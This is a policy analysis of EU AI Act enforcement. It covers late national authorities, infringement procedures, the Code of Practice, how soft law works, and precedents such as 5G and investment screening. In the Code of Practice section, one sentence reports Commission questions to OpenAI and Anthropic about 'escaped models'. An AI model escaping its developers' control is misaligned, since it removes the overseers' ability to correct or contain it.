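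The number of states without an authority may have fallen since. In early December, Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, said that only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked one, according to 5min.at's *EU verbietet Nacktbild-Apps* (2026). If she is right, Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia made a choice within about a month. The figure comes from Schilling, not the Commission, and does not show how many of the ten provisional choices have become final.

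### How the Commission can force a government to act

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late governments. Politico obtained his letter a few days before the 27 national leaders met in Dublin to discuss AI. He told governments to stop blaming the EU for falling behind in AI while missing their own deadlines.

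The proceedings he wants would fall under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts monthly infringements package* lists three stages: a letter of formal notice, a reasoned opinion and referral to the Court of Justice. A government normally has two months to answer the letter. If its answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue the reasoned opinion, which sets out the alleged breach and a final deadline. Article 259 also lets one government sue another after taking its complaint to the Commission, but governments very rarely do.

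If the Court finds a breach and the government still does nothing, the Commission can, after one more warning, return to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a financial penalty. Article 260 also lets the Commission ask for a penalty in its first case against a government, but only when that government has failed to notify national measures that implement a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win two cases before a late government paid anything.

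The treaty sets no time limit for the whole procedure. Cases about the single market have commonly taken around three years before reaching the Court, and a judgment usually takes up to two more. The Commission has moved faster when governments have failed to set up required authorities. Under the Digital Services Act, governments had to appoint national coordinators by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent its first letters that April, and in May 2025 it took five governments to the Court because they had not appointed a coordinator or had not given it the necessary powers.

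The Commission can also wait much longer before starting infringement proceedings. In November 2026 it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not designated all the authorities required by the EU's deforestation law, or had not notified the Commission of them. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 December 2023. The Commission tends to write sooner to governments that miss the deadline for implementing a directive. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes a round of letters over recent deadlines, including one to each of the 27 governments about industrial pollution rules.

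The Commission warned on its national authorities page that it could open infringement procedures against states that missed the AI Act's deadline. It is unclear whether the Commission has sent any formal letters. Politico's November article does not mention any, and in December Schilling accused the Commission of standing by.

In comments that the Council of the EU collected in early 2026, Ireland backed a German suggestion to extend the deadline or have the Commission hold off on infringement proceedings. In November, Politico still gave the deadline as August 2025, so it was apparently not extended. The Commission may have been reluctant to sue governments over a law it was asking them to amend, but the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since July.

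If the Commission sent letters in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act, the cases would reach the Court in early 2028. A first judgment would probably follow in 2029 or 2030, and any fine would come later. A letter can still put useful pressure on a government, because many governments comply before the Court rules. In its November package alone, the Commission closed 55 cases in which governments had resolved the problem.

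### Estonia's delay

The Commission has also criticised Estonia, which is not among the six states that Politico named. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* does not specify whether the criticism came in a formal letter. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, replied that preparations were under way and that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term. Estonia votes in March 2027, so those decisions would be at least 19 months late.

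Pakosta attributed part of the delay to the EU's decision to amend its AI legislation. This may explain why Estonia waited in 2026, but not why it missed the deadline, because the Commission only proposed the Omnibus three months later, in November 2025. She also argued that central supervision at EU level would be the best solution, and said that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading efforts on the issue.

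Central supervision would help Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people that needs much the same range of specialists as Germany to supervise far fewer companies. But in February 2026 Estonia asked that the AI Office handle only cross-border cases, so either its position has changed or it has a different body in mind. A single EU authority would also require new legislation. Until the EU adopts it, Estonia still has to appoint its own authority, and people there who suspect an employer of using a banned system may have no national authority with the power to investigate.

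### What the delays weaken

The Commission can supervise model developers even when member states are late in designating their national authorities, because its powers over developers do not depend on those authorities. It sent its first requests for information in August 2026, when at least 16 governments had not completed their designations.

Supervision of applications suffers more. From 2 August 2026 companies had to label deepfakes and make chatbots identify themselves as chatbots. Three days earlier Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that nobody there could enforce these rules because the government had wasted a year arguing about who should be responsible. The Greens are in opposition, but Politico's list confirms that Austria still had no authority in November.

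The Omnibus ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the AI Office share its enforcement. If a small company built such an app on another company's model, the case would normally fall to national authorities, but Austria would have no such body to act against it. An authority in another member state could ban the app in its own country and notify the other member states under the 30-day procedure, but no Austrian body could enforce the ban in Austria.

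Victims can also go to court themselves. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about these apps. That may help remove an app from the app stores, but it does not penalise the developer for breaking the ban. According to 5min.at, 81 members of the European Parliament have demanded that authorities enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints.

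The delays have done less harm than they would have under the Act's original timetable, because the Omnibus postponed many of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027. From then on, for example, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights and notify their market surveillance authority of the results, as Uuk reports. Governments that have not appointed such an authority have about a year before those notifications are due.

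### When a national authority needs information about a model

Supervising applications can also depend on information about the model. Suppose the Danish company licensed the model in its recruitment software from a frontier developer. The Dutch authority can demand the company's documentation, data and code, which should show what the company added. But the bias against women may come from the model itself, and the company probably knows little about how the developer trained it.

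The authority can ask the developer for its technical documentation, but only the Commission can compel the developer to hand it over. If the authority has tried everything appropriate and still cannot complete its investigation, Article 75 lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant to whether the software complies. The authority must keep this information confidential.

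This lets national authorities get information about a model without 27 separate investigations of the developer. However, the AI Office decides which information is relevant, and an authority can request a test of the model but cannot require one. The 30-day deadline applies only to investigations of high-risk systems. Many requests could also take the Office's few specialists away from its own inquiries.

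The Dutch authority would also have to check that it, and not the AI Office, was responsible for the case. CMS expects this boundary to cause difficulties with AI agents from the model's own developer, which in principle remain the AI Office's responsibility.

National authorities can help the AI Office in return. If the Dutch authority found the same bias in recruitment software from three companies that had licensed the same model, the Office would have good reason to question the model's developer. The Office is less likely to receive such evidence from countries where no authority is collecting complaints.

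## How non-binding instruments work, and whether they are faster

Governments have had a legal duty to appoint AI authorities since August 2025, but some still have not appointed any. Because a binding duty can take years to have any effect, governments and the Commission have a reason to try instruments that create no duty. Recommendations, conclusions, guidelines and codes avoid much or all of the legislative procedure, and some are quicker than legislation. But the code of practice that most large AI developers have signed took longer to write than the Digital Omnibus took to become law.

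### Who adopts them, and by what vote

Non-binding instruments still need somebody's agreement, and the number of people who must agree varies a good deal.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Commission recommendation | The commissioners | Simple majority of commissioners; governments have no vote |
| Council recommendation | Ministers in the Council | Qualified majority, or unanimity in fields where binding acts need it |
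| Council conclusions | Ministers in the Council | Consensus, by convention |
| European Council conclusions | Heads of state or government | Consensus, under the treaty |
| Guidelines | The Commission under the AI Act; national supervisors meeting in an EU agency in finance | Simple majority of commissioners; qualified majority of supervisors |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Independent experts write it and each company decides whether to sign | None, but the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate |

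Council conclusions can be harder to adopt than a law, because one government can usually hold up the whole text by objecting to a single sentence. In October 2020 the German presidency wanted the Council to adopt conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. Poland objected to the term "gender equality", which it said did not appear in the treaties. The other 26 governments, easily a qualified majority, could accept the text, but Germany had to issue it as "presidency conclusions", which carry less political weight.

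A joint statement, such as the September 2026 one covered in a later section, needs agreement only from the governments that sign it. This makes it easy to issue, but the governments whose cooperation matters most may not sign.

### What legal effect they have

The Court of Justice settled the basic rule in 1989, in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88). Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, blamed a hand condition on using a pneumatic drill. Belgium's list of occupational diseases did not include the condition, so the Belgian fund refused to compensate him. He relied on two Commission recommendations from the 1960s that asked governments to adopt a European list and to compensate workers for unlisted diseases if they could prove that their work had caused them.

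The Court held that the recommendations gave Grimaldi no rights he could enforce. But national judges had to take them into consideration, especially when they helped to explain national measures that implemented them, or when they supplemented binding EU rules. A judge can therefore decide against a recommendation but should not ignore it. The same reasoning should apply to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, since these also supplement binding rules.

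A government can do little in court to challenge an EU recommendation. Belgium tried to challenge a 2014 Commission recommendation on how governments should protect people who gamble online, arguing that it was an indirect attempt to harmonise gambling law, which the EU has never done. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), decided in 2018, the Court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the treaty lets EU institutions use recommendations to exhort and persuade, and that a recommendation can be annulled only if its content shows that it is meant to bind. Advocate General Bobek had advised the Court to let the case go ahead, arguing that recommendations can have legal effects without being binding.

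The Court left open another route, through the national courts, which French banks used in *FBF* (C-911/19). The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for ordinary customers. The French supervisor announced that it would comply and expected banks to do the same. The French banking federation challenged that announcement before the Conseil d'État, which asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. In 2021 the Court confirmed that the federation could not have challenged the guidelines directly, but it agreed to review them because a national court had asked. It said judges must check strictly whether an agency has stayed within its powers, and found that the Authority had.

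If the Council recommended that governments share their security agencies' evaluations of frontier models, such as the power-grid test in the earlier example, Article 346 would not be an obstacle because any government could decline. A government that thought the EU should not be asking could not have the recommendation annulled. Non-binding instruments are therefore most useful where the EU's power to legislate is doubtful, but the EU cannot make an unwilling government cooperate in those areas.

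### How the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came about

The Code of Practice is more specific than the duties it explains. For example, the Act requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for codes of practice in its original position on the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper that opposed untested rules for the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The codes appeared in the final negotiations, apparently as a compromise. The Act would impose duties, and providers could help write a voluntary code that explained how to meet them.

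The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts appointed by the Office led the drafting. The more than 1,400 participants included companies, academics, campaigners, copyright holders and the member states' representatives on the AI Board. They made over 1,600 written submissions and gave feedback in 40 workshops.

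The experts published drafts in November, December and March. They changed the structure between drafts, and the second draft was almost twice as long as the first. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

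### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a list of 26 initial signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI. Some small companies from the first list were no longer on it, and a few new ones had joined.

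Meta refused to sign the Code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, are not on the list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration also objected to the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

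Few companies can build a frontier model, so who signs a code matters more than how many sign. A refusal by one of these companies leaves a larger gap than it would in a code for a crowded industry. Hardly anyone would notice if one signatory left the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which had attracted around 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

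### What a signature changes

The Act imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how they prove compliance. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code and will trust them more because they are open about their methods. A provider that does not sign must report what it does instead. The Commission expects the provider to explain why this is enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

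Signing a code may also reduce a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. For the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the Commission also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Act if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act but does not prove it. The Code is therefore weaker than an official EU technical standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory can leave at any time. The Commission can still question signatories, and in November it sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code, about their escaped models. To fine either company for its conduct in those incidents, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. Breaking a commitment under the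 Code would be useful evidence but not enough by itself.

In practice, though, the Code is starting to be read like a law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, as a judge would interpret a statute, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also contains a detailed checklist for companies. The open letter to EU leaders in November likewise asked for the Code to be "fully enforced" along with the Act, as Uuk reports, although only the Act can be enforced.

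### Whether the Commission can make the Code binding

Until July 2026, the original Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what this meant for a company that had not signed. On one reading, the Code would have become the only way to show compliance, so Meta could no longer have used its own methods. The committee of member-state representatives that checks implementing acts could have blocked the approval by qualified majority.

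The Digital Omnibus removed this power six days before the Commission could begin to fine model providers. Under the new paragraph in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission also assesses codes alone, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously, the AI Office and the Board assessed them together. Member state governments thus lost their formal share in the assessment, though it would be politically awkward for the Commission to endorse a code that most of them thought too weak.

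The Commission can still impose "common rules" by implementing act, using the same committee procedure. According to Holistic AI's *Article 56*, a copy of the amended text, it may do this if a code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers it inadequate. The Code was finished in time, so the Commission would have to find it inadequate, reversing its endorsement of August 2025. It could probably justify this if new models had dangers that the Code did not cover, since Article 56 requires it to keep monitoring codes. A company might reply that the power applied only to the first assessment, a point no court has considered.

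The Commission can replace the Code with rules that bind every provider if the Code fails, but it cannot extend a Code that works well to the companies that refused to sign. The threat of common rules still gives companies a reason to keep the Code credible, because they would have less influence over rules that the Commission wrote.

### How long each instrument took

To compare speed, the table below measures the time taken by laws and recommendations from the Commission's proposal. The Code had no formal proposal, so its count begins with the opening meeting.

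| Instrument | Binding? | Start | Adoption | Time taken | First practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 38 months | In force on 1 August 2024; first bans applied on 2 February 2025 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Yes | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 7½ months | Postponed duties from 27 July 2026 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No | 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 9 months | Providers could rely on it from August 2025 |
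| COVID travel recommendation | No | 4 September 2020 | 13 October 2020 | 39 days | First common map on 15 October 2020 |
| COVID certificate regulation | Yes | 17 March 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 89 days | Applied from 1 July 2021 |

The fastest of the five instruments was non-binding and the slowest was binding, but non-binding instruments were not consistently faster among the three in between. The Code, which is non-binding, took about seven weeks longer than the binding Omnibus, or nearly four months longer if the count starts with the AI Office's invitation in July 2024. The Code also depended on the AI Act, since a company would have had little reason to sign a code about duties that did not exist. Its safety commitments came more than four years after the Act was proposed in April 2021.

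The AI Act is also an unfair example of how slow binding law is. Parliament and the Council were regulating a whole technology for the first time, and they had to add rules on models to the Commission's proposal after ChatGPT appeared halfway through. The Omnibus, by contrast, mostly adjusted existing rules and dates.

### The two COVID instruments

The two COVID instruments make a better comparison because they dealt with travel inside the EU during the same pandemic. In summer 2020 governments were closing borders and ordering quarantines by different criteria, so neighbours could disagree about whether a region was safe. The Council's recommendation introduced a common colour-coded map. A region was green, for example, if it had fewer than 25 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks and under 4% of tests were positive. Governments were not supposed to restrict travellers from green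 regions. They could require a test or quarantine for people from orange and red ones, and were asked to give notice of new restrictions.

Ministers approved this within six weeks, partly because it left the most sensitive decision, whether to require quarantine, to each government. The map appeared promptly, but governments kept applying their own rules to it. The European Court of Auditors, which examines whether EU policies work, later concluded that member states' restrictions had remained largely uncoordinated.

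The certificate regulation took 50 days longer. It obliged every member state to issue free certificates of vaccination, testing or recovery in a common format, and to accept those from other states on the same terms as its own. Parliament used an urgent procedure and reached a deal with the Council on 20 May. Parliament had wanted to stop governments from imposing extra quarantine on certificate holders and to make tests free, but it settled for a duty to avoid extra restrictions unless necessary and proportionate, and for EU money towards the cost of tests.

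The regulation had a much clearer effect. The auditors judged the certificate a success, and countries outside the EU joined the system. Travellers could rely on a valid certificate at the border, whereas the map gave no one any rights.

Binding and non-binding instruments also complemented each other. In January 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the regulation, a voluntary network of national health authorities adopted guidelines on vaccination certificates. The network developed technical specifications while the law was under negotiation, so the system was largely ready when the law passed. On the day the regulation was signed, the Council amended its recommendation so that certificate holders could generally travel without further tests or quarantine.

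On this evidence, choosing a recommendation saved the EU less than two months. This is only one pair of cases, and the certificate's negotiators could build on what governments had already agreed about travel. But if the EU needed a common rule after a serious AI incident, it should not assume that a regulation would take years.

### What makes an instrument fast

The most obvious advantage of a non-binding instrument is that fewer institutions can stop it. The Council could adopt its travel recommendation without Parliament, and the Commission can issue its own recommendations without either. Hartlapp (2019), in *Soft law implementation in the EU multilevel system*, gives this lighter procedure as one reason policy-making is easier with such instruments. This advantage can disappear, as it did with the Code. Parliament and the Council had no vote on it, but the AI Office consulted over a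 thousand participants, and the text was useless unless the main developers signed.

Agreement also comes more easily when nobody gives up power. Governments accepted the map because they kept control of quarantine, and accepted the certificate regulation because they could still restrict travel for good reasons. The parts of the Omnibus that were hardest to agree on transferred supervision to the AI Office or moved products from one set of rules to another. A binding law that leaves such powers where they are can therefore pass faster than a non-binding text that threatens somebody's interests.

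Non-binding texts are usually easier to revise. When new variants of the virus spread in January 2021, the Commission proposed a change to the travel recommendation and the Council adopted it a week later, faster than any law could have been amended. The Code is less flexible, since the AI Office has only promised to review it at least every two years and must then invite each company to sign the new version. The Act was first amended about two years after its adoption (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

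Urgency speeds up both binding and non-binding instruments. The certificate had to be ready for the summer holidays, on which several economies depended, and the Omnibus had to take effect before the high-risk duties did. The Code also had a statutory deadline, but missing it had little consequence for the participants, because the duties it explained began only in August and the fines started a year after that.

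These comparisons also have a selection problem. If governments use non-binding instruments for easy questions and legislation for hard ones, the non-binding instruments will look fast even if the procedure makes no difference. A government may also vote quickly for a recommendation because it does not intend to follow it. The same doubt applies to the EU's 5G security toolbox and its recommendation on outbound investment, both covered in the next section.

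Selection can also work the other way, because the EU often uses recommendations where governments have refused to give it legislative powers, and these can be the most contested questions. Conclusions that fail for lack of consensus may leave little public trace, so a list of adopted texts makes the procedure look smoother than it is. A fair test would compare similar questions that the EU had handled through different procedures for unrelated reasons, and the COVID pair only roughly meets that standard.

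### What national authorities and courts do with them

A quick recommendation is of little use if governments ignore it. Researchers have studied this in some detail outside AI. They call rules that do not bind but are meant to influence behaviour "soft law". *EU soft law in the member states* (Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Ştefan, 2021) collects studies from ten member states on competition, financial regulation, the environment and social policy. The studies find that national authorities and courts do take soft law into consideration.

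How member states use non-binding EU guidance varies widely. According to van Dam (2022), in *Review of Eliantonio, M.; Korkea-aho, E.; Stefan, O. (2021) EU soft law*, some governments turn it into national law, some turn it into guidance of their own, and others apply it directly. Courts mostly use it to help interpret the law, but a few have treated competition guidance as if it were binding. In Hungary, where judges and officials traditionally keep close to the text of the law, EU guidance still has limited influence. Authorities in several countries adopt it without saying where it came from, so a company may not realise that a national rule is based on non-binding EU guidance.

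Hofmann, a contributor to the book, found that authorities and courts were more likely to use guidance that interprets a binding EU law than guidance that stands alone. National AI authorities will therefore probably take the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act seriously, since they have to apply the Act. They would be less likely to use a free-standing recommendation to share security tests, especially where no authority has the job of responding to it.

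Hartlapp's own research on Germany shows how an EU body can improve those prospects. She examined four sets of guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities agency, and interviewed officials and other experts. ESMA cannot force national supervisors to follow its guidelines, but a supervisor that does not comply must notify ESMA and explain why. Interviewees compared having to explain to "being in the pillory". All four sets took effect in Germany. The financial regulator put three into circulars or information sheets, and the government changed legislation in response to two.

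Most soft law has no such mechanism and no deadline, and Hartlapp points out that officials may not even know an instrument exists. She separates this neglect from resistance, in which officials know about the instrument and decide not to follow it. The EU can fix neglect with better publicity or a translation, but neither will persuade a government that objects to sharing its secrets.

A duty to comply or explain might suit the sharing of AI evaluations. A government could keep a test secret but would have to tell the other governments that it was doing so and give at least a general reason. Governments would find this harder to refuse than a recommendation, but would accept it more readily than a duty to disclose. The duty would still need a basis in binding law, as ESMA's guidelines have. An intelligence service might also argue that even admitting a test exists reveals too much.

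Conditions in Germany were also favourable to soft law, because the country has a large, experienced financial regulator that already used circulars, and the guidelines supplemented binding rules. A small authority with two or three AI specialists might copy EU guidance faithfully because it cannot write its own, or might never read it. Van Dam notes that the research focuses more on whether soft law is legitimate than on whether it achieves its aims.

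### Whether they bypass parliaments and courts

The main objection to soft law is that officials can use it to make policy without going through elected legislators. In a 2007 resolution, the European Parliament complained that the Commission sometimes used such instruments in place of legislation. National parliaments have even less say, because their eight-week subsidiarity check covers only draft legislative acts. Korkea-aho, in *EU Soft Law in Domestic Legal Systems*, questions the claim that soft law protects national autonomy because governments may ignore it. Soft law becomes harder to ignore once a government must publicly justify its refusal or its courts start to rely on the guidance.

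Hartlapp argues that the lack of democratic approval matters most when an instrument creates losers. If everyone gains from a common format for incident reports, few people will mind that Parliament did not vote on it. The lack of a vote matters more for a code that decides how much risk the public must accept, or what a company owes to copyright holders. The German officials she interviewed saw little problem with ESMA's guidelines because the arguments had taken place during drafting. But she found three decisions in which German courts critically discussed the lack of legitimacy of non-binding guidelines.

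The Code of Practice is easier to defend than many non-binding instruments. Parliament and the Council adopted the duties it explains, and its drafters consulted far more people than usually comment on a Commission recommendation. A company can use other methods instead, and if the Commission fines it, the Court of Justice can decide whether it complied with the Act.

People who think the Code is too weak have fewer options. A campaign group cannot make the experts add a safeguard, and a court would probably refuse to annul the Code or the Commission's view that it is adequate. The group could complain to the AI Office or lobby the governments on the AI Board, but since July the Board has only given an opinion.

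## Four earlier regimes that left decisions to member states

Governments agree quickly to texts that leave their powers alone, as they did with the COVID travel map. It is harder to predict what they will do afterwards, but the EU has several years of experience with such agreements outside AI. It has asked governments to review their companies' investments abroad, limit risky suppliers in mobile networks, and consult each other about foreign takeovers. The EU goes further in data protection, where a majority of national authorities can overrule the authority in charge of a case.

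### Reviewing investments abroad

In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission acknowledged that hardly anybody in the EU tracked outbound investment, the money European companies put into businesses elsewhere. It worried that companies could pass on sensitive know-how along with the money. On 15 January 2025 it adopted Recommendation 2025/63, which asked member states to review outbound investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission urges Member States to review outbound investments* (2025) describes the concern as technology leaking to actors who might use it to undermine international peace and security.

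The Commission wanted governments to review investments completed since the start of 2021. According to Mondaq's *European Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments*, the review covered every destination outside the EU, including the United States, and investments that companies routed through a subsidiary or holding company. Governments could focus on riskier countries, but the Commission did not name any.

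A government that took part would set up a contact point, question investors, and assess the risks, but nobody had to stop an investment. Baker McKenzie's *EU issues recommendation on outbound investment screening mechanisms* (2025) gives 15 July 2025 as the date for a progress report and 30 June 2026 for a full one. It also describes the recommendation as urging governments to introduce screening mechanisms, but other accounts are more modest and probably more accurate. Cuatrecasas' *EU FDI Screening* calls the recommendation a "time-limited, risk-mapping exercise". According to ERA Portal Austria's *EC Recommendation calls on Member States to review outbound investments* (2025), the Commission would use the results to decide whether the EU or governments needed to do more.

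A recommendation is not binding, so a government could refuse all of this. Even a willing government could lack the means to carry out the review, because the recommendation gave it no power to make investors answer.

Both reporting dates have passed. The Commission does not appear to have published how many governments reported, or to have proposed any outbound screening since June 2026. In January 2025, Pomana, Guerrero and Saké (2025) asked in *EU Commission’s New Outbound Investment Recommendation* whether the recommendation was the start of a new screening regime, and there is still no public sign of one.

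Commercial secrecy may explain why the reports are not public, since they would describe individual deals, but not why there is no simple count. A government that ignores the outbound recommendation does not have to give reasons, unlike a financial supervisor that departs from ESMA's guidelines.

### Restricting suppliers of 5G networks

The EU's toolbox for securing 5G mobile networks is not binding either, but national governments wrote it themselves. They adopted it unanimously in January 2020, as Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, recalled in *Speech by Commissioner Breton on the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2023). At the time, the United States was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer that had built much of Europe's mobile equipment.

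The toolbox contains strategic measures, such as giving regulators stronger powers and making operators use more than one supplier, and technical ones, such as tighter control over who can access a network. Under its most contentious measure, governments should assess suppliers and restrict or exclude high-risk ones from sensitive parts of the network. These parts include the core, which routes traffic, and the access network of antennas and base stations. A supplier can be high-risk because a foreign government could interfere with it, even if nobody has found a fault in its equipment.

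The EU's 5G security toolbox did not name any companies, so each government decided for itself which suppliers to restrict. Sweden excluded Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from new 5G networks in October 2020. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024, and gave them until the end of 2026 to remove the two companies' components from the core of their 5G networks.

In June 2023 the governments published a second progress report, based on information they had given one another. According to the 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*, 23 of the 27 had strengthened their regulators' powers. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted report on Member States' progress in implementing the EU Toolbox* reports that 24 had adopted or were preparing laws that would let authorities assess suppliers and restrict risky ones. Only ten had imposed restrictions.

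More than three years after the unanimous agreement, most governments had given themselves the power or were about to, but most had not used it. The count of ten may somewhat understate the toolbox's effect, because an operator that never bought from Huawei needs no ban and others may have switched supplier to avoid one. Still, the progress report warned of a "clear risk of persisting dependency" on high-risk suppliers, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU publishes second report on member states’ progress in implementing Toolbox*. Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026) reports that some countries had still not removed the equipment in January 2026 because it was expensive to replace.

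That month the Commission proposed to make supplier restrictions binding through a revised Cybersecurity Act, usually called CSA2. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said at a press conference that the measures had to become mandatory because not all member states had implemented them, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*. The proposal covers 18 sectors, including electricity, water, cloud services and medical devices.

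Under the proposal, the Commission or at least three governments could start a risk assessment. The Commission could then designate a country outside the EU as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. These suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Companies in the 18 sectors might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove key components.

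Governments broadly liked the proposal's plans for ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, but not the supplier rules. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that several entered scrutiny reservations on how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether Article 114 was an appropriate legal basis, because national security is reserved to member states. Advocate General Ćapeta of the Court of Justice has since given them support by arguing in *Elisa Eesti*, a case about Estonia's refusal to let a mobile operator use Huawei equipment, that the EU cannot determine "what is necessary for and how to protect the security of the Member States". The Court had not yet ruled when Mondaq reported her opinion.

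Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that by July many governments wanted a larger role in decisions on suppliers, countries and emergency measures. They also proposed making the 36-month deadline more flexible, depending on the risk and on whether operators had alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

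At the end of November the EU dropped its plan to designate countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, attributes the decision to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing, citing Politico. The EU would keep the power to restrict individual companies, so Huawei remains exposed to restrictions, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it would not even name high-risk adversaries.

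CSA2 is therefore still a proposal, and the governments' changes bind nobody until the Council and Parliament agree on a text. Even if they agreed early in 2027 and the Commission published its list of suppliers immediately, mobile operators would have until 2030 to comply, ten years after all 27 governments agreed that high-risk suppliers were a problem.

### Screening foreign investors

Regulation 2019/452, which has applied since October 2020, created a duty to exchange information about foreign takeovers instead of a common EU list of risks. When a member state formally screens an investment from outside the EU, for example an American company's purchase of a Danish chip designer, it must notify the Commission and the other member states. They can ask questions and send comments, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The screening government then decides alone whether to allow the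 investment, attach conditions or block it.

The 2019 regulation also did not require governments to have a screening system, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Update To The EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that 14 had none when the regulation entered into force. A foreign company could therefore buy a business in one of those states without screening and use it as a base for the rest of the EU.

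Member states closed this gap although no law required them to. By the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025), 24 of them had screening laws, and the other three adopted theirs in 2025. The Commission had encouraged them and helped with drafting, but it also credits Russia's war against Ukraine, which made governments more anxious about who owned their infrastructure. It is hard to say how much the regulation contributed.

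Notifications rose from 414 in 2021 to 667 in 2025, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, and the number of governments sending them rose from 13 to 21. The table shows the latest two years, with figures mainly from A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that national authorities handled | 3,136 | 4,773 |
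| Share that they formally screened | 41% | 38% |
| Investments notified to the Commission and other governments | 477 | 667 |
| Share of notified investments that the Commission examined in depth | 8% | 12% |
| Share on which other governments commented | 3% | 6% |
| Share on which the Commission issued an opinion | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Share of decided cases that governments blocked | 1% | 1% |

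The 40% jump in notifications matches a rise of about 40% in the number of investments that governments formally screened. They notified roughly 37% of what they screened in both years, so the jump doesn't show a growing willingness to share. Much of what they did not notify probably fell outside the regulation, since Spain, for one, also screens some investors from within the EU. Participation is also uneven. Austria, France, Italy and Spain sent 65% of the notifications in 2025, and six governments sent none.

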